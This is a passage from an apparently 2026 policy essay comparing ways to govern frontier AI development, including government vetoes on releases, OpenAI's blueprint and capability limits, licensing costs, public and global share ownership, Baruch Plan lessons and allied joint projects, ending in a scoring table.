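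How much the 90-day wait would slow a lab depends on how much AI contributes to its research. Suppose the lab finishes a better model every six months, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. With the wait, the lab would use the old model for half of each six months. It would make 6.6 months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of 7.2, a loss of about 8%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would make 9 months' worth instead of 12, a loss of 25%. The rule would therefore slow research a little now and much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is when people would most need the time.

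It could also use up the American lead. If the United States were 24 months from superintelligence and China 30 months, an 8% slowdown would move the American date to about month 26, and a 25% slowdown would move it to month 32, after China. Amodei rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. To protect the lead, he would combine his domestic rules with three bills that tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and make theft and distillation harder. China would take part in talks on AI safety but would have no say over American models.

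Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would bind a lab that wanted to evade it. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed very little. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Labs also haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised in September, partly to protect trade secrets. A regulator that could demand documents and fine companies would have a better chance of getting useful reports, but it would still need reliable tests for dangers such as loss of control, which nobody has yet.

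Some politicians think a veto is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would prevent the official from approving such a model, but Congress would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough to test for it.

### OpenAI's alternatives

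OpenAI has made two proposals, neither of which gives the government a veto. Its June blueprint for a federal law would require the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't stop a release, whatever it found. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

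The blueprint would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal system whose tests and definitions don't exist yet. Khan also worries that if Congress cancelled the state laws first, there might be no working rules for years. Even apparently simple definitions take time. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later it still wasn't settled which incidents companies must report.

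She finds the blueprint's disclosure rules the easiest to put into practice, because labs already publish safety reports that Congress could use as a model. But a lab would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to keep secret. The annual auditor would check only whether the lab had followed its framework. Khan suggests that labs also file a complete version with a regulator, who could check whether the public version left out anything important.

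The second proposal comes from an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's. They worry that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. They want labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still supervise what the models do.

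OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

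The essay names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI itself says a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same, which is a good argument for a law. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that labs run this risk even when they share safety information without an intermediary.

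Ball, who wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI, proposes something between the two companies' positions. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify labs that met a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers did with its models. Competing certifiers could try different methods and adapt faster than an agency. But the most reckless lab could refuse to take part. Amodei opposes any such protection because he wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule.

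### Would a licence protect the biggest labs?

David Sacks, the co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that testing has fixed costs that large labs can absorb and small ones can't, according to an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be about 0.01% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it first sold shares to the public in November, but it would ruin many start-ups.

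The strength of this objection depends on which models need testing. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks was criticising a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, about a hundredth of what leading models use. A threshold near the frontier would exempt almost every start-up, but it would also miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. Ball estimated in 2025 that training methods were becoming roughly four or five times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match today's leading models in about three years. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models, which would exempt small firms however much computing power they used. It would also exempt a small firm that turned an open-weight model into something dangerous, so the government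 would need other rules for that case.

Sacks also thinks the tests would take too long. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar plan, for a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. In August Sacks called that idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win as a result, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

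The missed deadlines that worry Khan and the queues that worry Sacks both depend on the number of testers. Suppose five labs each release six models a year, and a team needs a month to test one. Two teams could test only 24 of the 30 models. The other six would go on sale untested under OpenAI's blueprint, while under Amodei's plan they would wait, and the queue would grow by six every year. A third team would solve both problems, and its salaries would be trivial compared with what the labs spend. The harder problem is a test that takes much longer than a month, as a thorough search for hidden loyalties might.

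Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company. He says Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but never discusses how to make sure that the officials with power over it are trustworthy too. This is a bit unfair, since Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. But Le Pogam is right to worry, because an official could use a veto to punish a lab for its politics.

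American officials already have something close to a veto, though, as the June export order showed. A law would restrain them more than the present system does if it limited the grounds for blocking a model, required written reasons, allowed a quick appeal and stopped officials from using export controls to get around it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) consider such improvised uses of old laws a poor substitute for new ones. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection.

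A law is more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026, but still not very likely. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote for the law.

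### The state as a shareholder

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Sanders's bill would impose a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares that come with votes and board seats. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion, or about $125 for each person in the United States, and a 50% stake was worth $426 billion, or about $1,250 per person. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, the stakes would be worth $70 billion and $700 billion.

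A 5% stake without votes would give the government income but no control. The government would receive 5% of any dividends and could sell the shares at a profit if their price rose. The stake wouldn't let it choose directors, dismiss the chief executive, see test results or delay a release. Even with votes, it would have little influence, because the other shareholders would have 19 times as many.

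The U.S. government's existing stakes show that financial interest and control can be separated. In 2025 it used $8.9 billion in promised grants to buy about 10% of Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries a veto over some decisions but no right to profits. A golden share in each lab would be far more useful than 5% of OpenAI for giving the public a say over dangerous models. An ordinary tax would be a better way to share the profits, because it would cover every lab and wouldn't depend on a company's offer.

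Sanders's bill would give the government control. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and it could usually win votes too, since many small shareholders don't take part. If it held half of every frontier lab, it could order them all to slow down at once, which no lab can do alone. But it could also use that power for the purposes that make a single government project dangerous. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, directors appointed by the government could have pressed the board to end the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wouldn't have needed to exclude the company, and there might have been no court case.

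The bill would also face a constitutional challenge. Shareholders would argue that a levy of half a company is a seizure of property, not a tax. If the courts agreed, the government would owe OpenAI's shareholders alone $426 billion at the March valuation.

The state would have conflicting interests as owner, customer and regulator. As an owner it would want the company to grow, as a customer it would want models with few restrictions, and as a regulator it should sometimes stop a release. If delaying a dangerous model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, then at the March valuation a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $4 billion, and one with 50% would lose about $43 billion. Owning shares in only one lab would also tempt officials to be stricter with its rivals. Sanders's two bills conflict in the same way, since a ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of the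 shares the government had just acquired.

Kalash's proposal for a separate public fund with limited votes would reduce this conflict. But the less power the fund has over the company, the less the public gains besides money. None of these plans gives China or any other country a role. They would affect the race with China only if the government used its votes to change how fast a lab works or how secure it is.

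### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in private companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host country would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products or even halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

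Bostrom hopes international ownership of AGI labs would make AGI less threatening to everyone who didn't build it. A Chinese state fund that owned part of an American lab would profit from the lab's success, so China might have less reason to race or to sabotage it. Powerful investors in many countries would also want to protect the lab from seizure. He thinks long-established property law may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. The plan is also close to what already exists, so governments could adopt it quickly.

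Bostrom argues that AGI companies open to investors worldwide would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project that benefited them all equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits further.

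The comparison is less favourable on power. Each American adult would in theory have one vote over a national project, but a shareholder's votes depend on wealth. Bostrom also suggests classes of shares with different voting power, for example one vote for each Class A share, 10 for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C. Class C could go to a few key parties as founder shares.

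If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% were Class B and 1% were Class C, every 100 shares would carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and Class C owners would have about 85% of them. Bostrom suggests that one country might be allowed to own up to 20% of the company. If China bought that much in Class A shares, it would get a fifth of the dividends but only 1.7% of the votes. That would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who feared that the United States would use superintelligence against them.

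The bigger problem is making the promise not to seize the company credible. A government would have the strongest reason to break it just as AGI became decisive, and one Congress can't stop the next from changing the law. Bostrom suggests spreading the data centres over several countries, so that those countries could seize them if the US government broke its promise. He also mentions hardware that a group of countries could disable remotely if enough of them agreed. Both ideas would make an American takeover harder, but data centres in more countries would give spies more places to steal the weights.

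If the promise held, it would remove the state's last resort against a company that had become too powerful. This matters most in the version with a single AGI company, because governments would help that company buy its competitors or hold them back. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. He notes that with several, if one lab gave up a harmful but profitable product, another might sell it instead.

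Part of this arrangement already exists. Anthropic's November share sale was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On November 30, anyone with a brokerage account could buy a share for about $99. But no government has promised not to take over a frontier lab. The US government can also block foreign investments it considers a security risk, and it would probably object to a large Chinese stake.

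### The Baruch Plan

Joint control by several governments would address a weakness of the other arrangements, which leave the final say with one country's government. The United States proposed something like this for atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb.

That March, a State Department committee recommended an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee thought inspections wouldn't be enough, because a country could quickly convert a peaceful plant to military use. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, adding swift punishment for countries that broke the rules and insisting that no country be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

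The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with countries banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before they agreed on controls. Soviet leaders also refused to give up their veto in an organisation where the United States had more allies, or to let a foreign authority run plants on their territory. Meanwhile, they were building their own bomb. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

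An AI agreement would face the same dispute over who goes first. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it gave up its lead, while China would want the United States to slow down first. Smaller steps might help. If both countries made concessions in ten equal stages, a country that cheated would gain only one stage's advantage before the other stopped cooperating.

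AI is easier to control than atomic energy in one respect. Belfield notes that each internationally controlled nuclear good with civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. But the problem that worried the committee in 1946 is worse with AI, because a data centre that serves customers can switch to training a dangerous model without any visible change to the building. China also already has capable labs, so it would be giving up much more than the Soviet Union would have in 1946.

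### Allies first, or everyone?

Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would not need China's consent. The partners would start with a pilot project, add money if it worked, and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects. They would run all of their largest training runs at heavily guarded shared sites. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

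A separate treaty would give China a reason to accept some rules and inspections, because countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. The agency could register each chip, track who owned it and carry out random checks. This incentive is weaker if Washington sells China chips without requiring any AI safety rules, as it has begun to do with the H200, or if Huawei catches up with Nvidia.

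Belfield wrote in 2024 that training costs would soon be too high for almost any company. Private investors have kept paying, so the labs need a public partner less than he expected. A partnership may now have to offer them something they can't buy, such as protection by intelligence agencies or guaranteed electricity. US allies have more to gain than the labs do. After losing access to Mythos 5 in June, they would presumably want a project in which Washington couldn't cut them off without a vote.

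Two existing organisations show how such votes might work. European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member state pays according to its national income but has one vote on the council, so no single country controls it. CERN publishes its research, which suits physics, but an AI project that did the same would give its methods to every government. CERN can also be slow. Its largest particle collider produced its first beam in 2008, fourteen years after the council approved it.

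The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, with countries' votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, started with about 61%. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit within a year, largely because Comsat had already ordered it. The United States kept control, while its partners got a share of the system and the right to use it. The Soviet Union stayed out and later helped set up a rival network, but China joined in 1977.

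Washington would be much more likely to accept an AI project modelled on Intelsat. The voting rules would determine whether allies could restrain the United States. With 61% of the votes, it could win any ordinary vote alone, but if training or releasing a new model required a two-thirds majority, the United States would need at least one partner to agree.

A stricter rule would let any member stop a training run. If five members each had an independent 20% chance of objecting to a run, they would block about 67% of proposed runs. That would be very cautious, but the member with the best labs might leave and continue alone. The partners could reduce this risk if each controlled something the others needed. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying chipmaking machines to a country that left.

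China could in principle join a project of either kind, as it did Intelsat. But full membership would give it access to model weights and training methods, so the United States would probably refuse unless China had already accepted inspections and had little left to gain from secrecy. A more realistic first step would be to agree on a safety rule without running a project together. In late November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the idea. The principle is easy to accept because it doesn't yet forbid anything specific.

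### How the arrangements compare

The table scores each arrangement from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The scores are judgements that reasonable people could dispute. They assume that governments set up each arrangement roughly as its supporters intend, which is generous, especially to joint control. Adding up an arrangement's scores would be a mistake, because someone who expects an AI-enabled coup should give the second column far more weight than someone who mainly fears China. The public equity scores assume a 50% stake with voting rights, since a small stake without them would change almost nothing.

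| Arrangement | Preventing an authoritarian state from getting there first | Preventing abuse of power at home | Safety | Democratic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 3: American labs lead, but a determined state could probably steal their weights | 2: Rival labs check each other, but officials can act in secret and few rules limit a lab's leaders | 2: Promises are voluntary, and competition punishes delay | 2: Congress has set few rules, and companies decide most things privately |
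| Private ownership with a public veto | 4: Security rules protect the lead, though waiting periods use up some of it | 4: Several labs remain, and officials must give reasons that a court can review | 4: The rules bind every lab and cover internal use, but good tests are still missing | 4: Elected legislators set the limits, though companies still choose what to build |
| Public equity (50% with votes) | 3: Shares alone neither protect weights nor slow China | 2: Officials gain influence over every model from inside the company | 3: The state could slow all the labs together, but would lose money by doing so | 3: The public gets board seats and income, but the directors may work in secret |
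| Open global investment | 2: Rivals have less reason to race, but foreign data centres are easier to steal from | 3: Seizure by the state is harder, but a few shareholders may control the company | 2: Investors want fast growth, so safety depends on separate regulation | 2: Votes depend on wealth, and most people own no shares |
| Joint control by several countries | 3: Allies can combine their chips and export controls, but may take years to agree | 4: No single government commands the project | 4: Members can refuse a dangerous step, if the voting rules let them | 3: Several elected governments share control, but voters have little direct influence |
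| Government project | 3: Weights are better protected, but China has more reason to race or attack | 1: One leader may command both the army and the best AI | 3: It can stop without losing to another American lab, but outsiders find fewer of its mistakes | 2: Voters choose the president, but secrecy hides the project from them |
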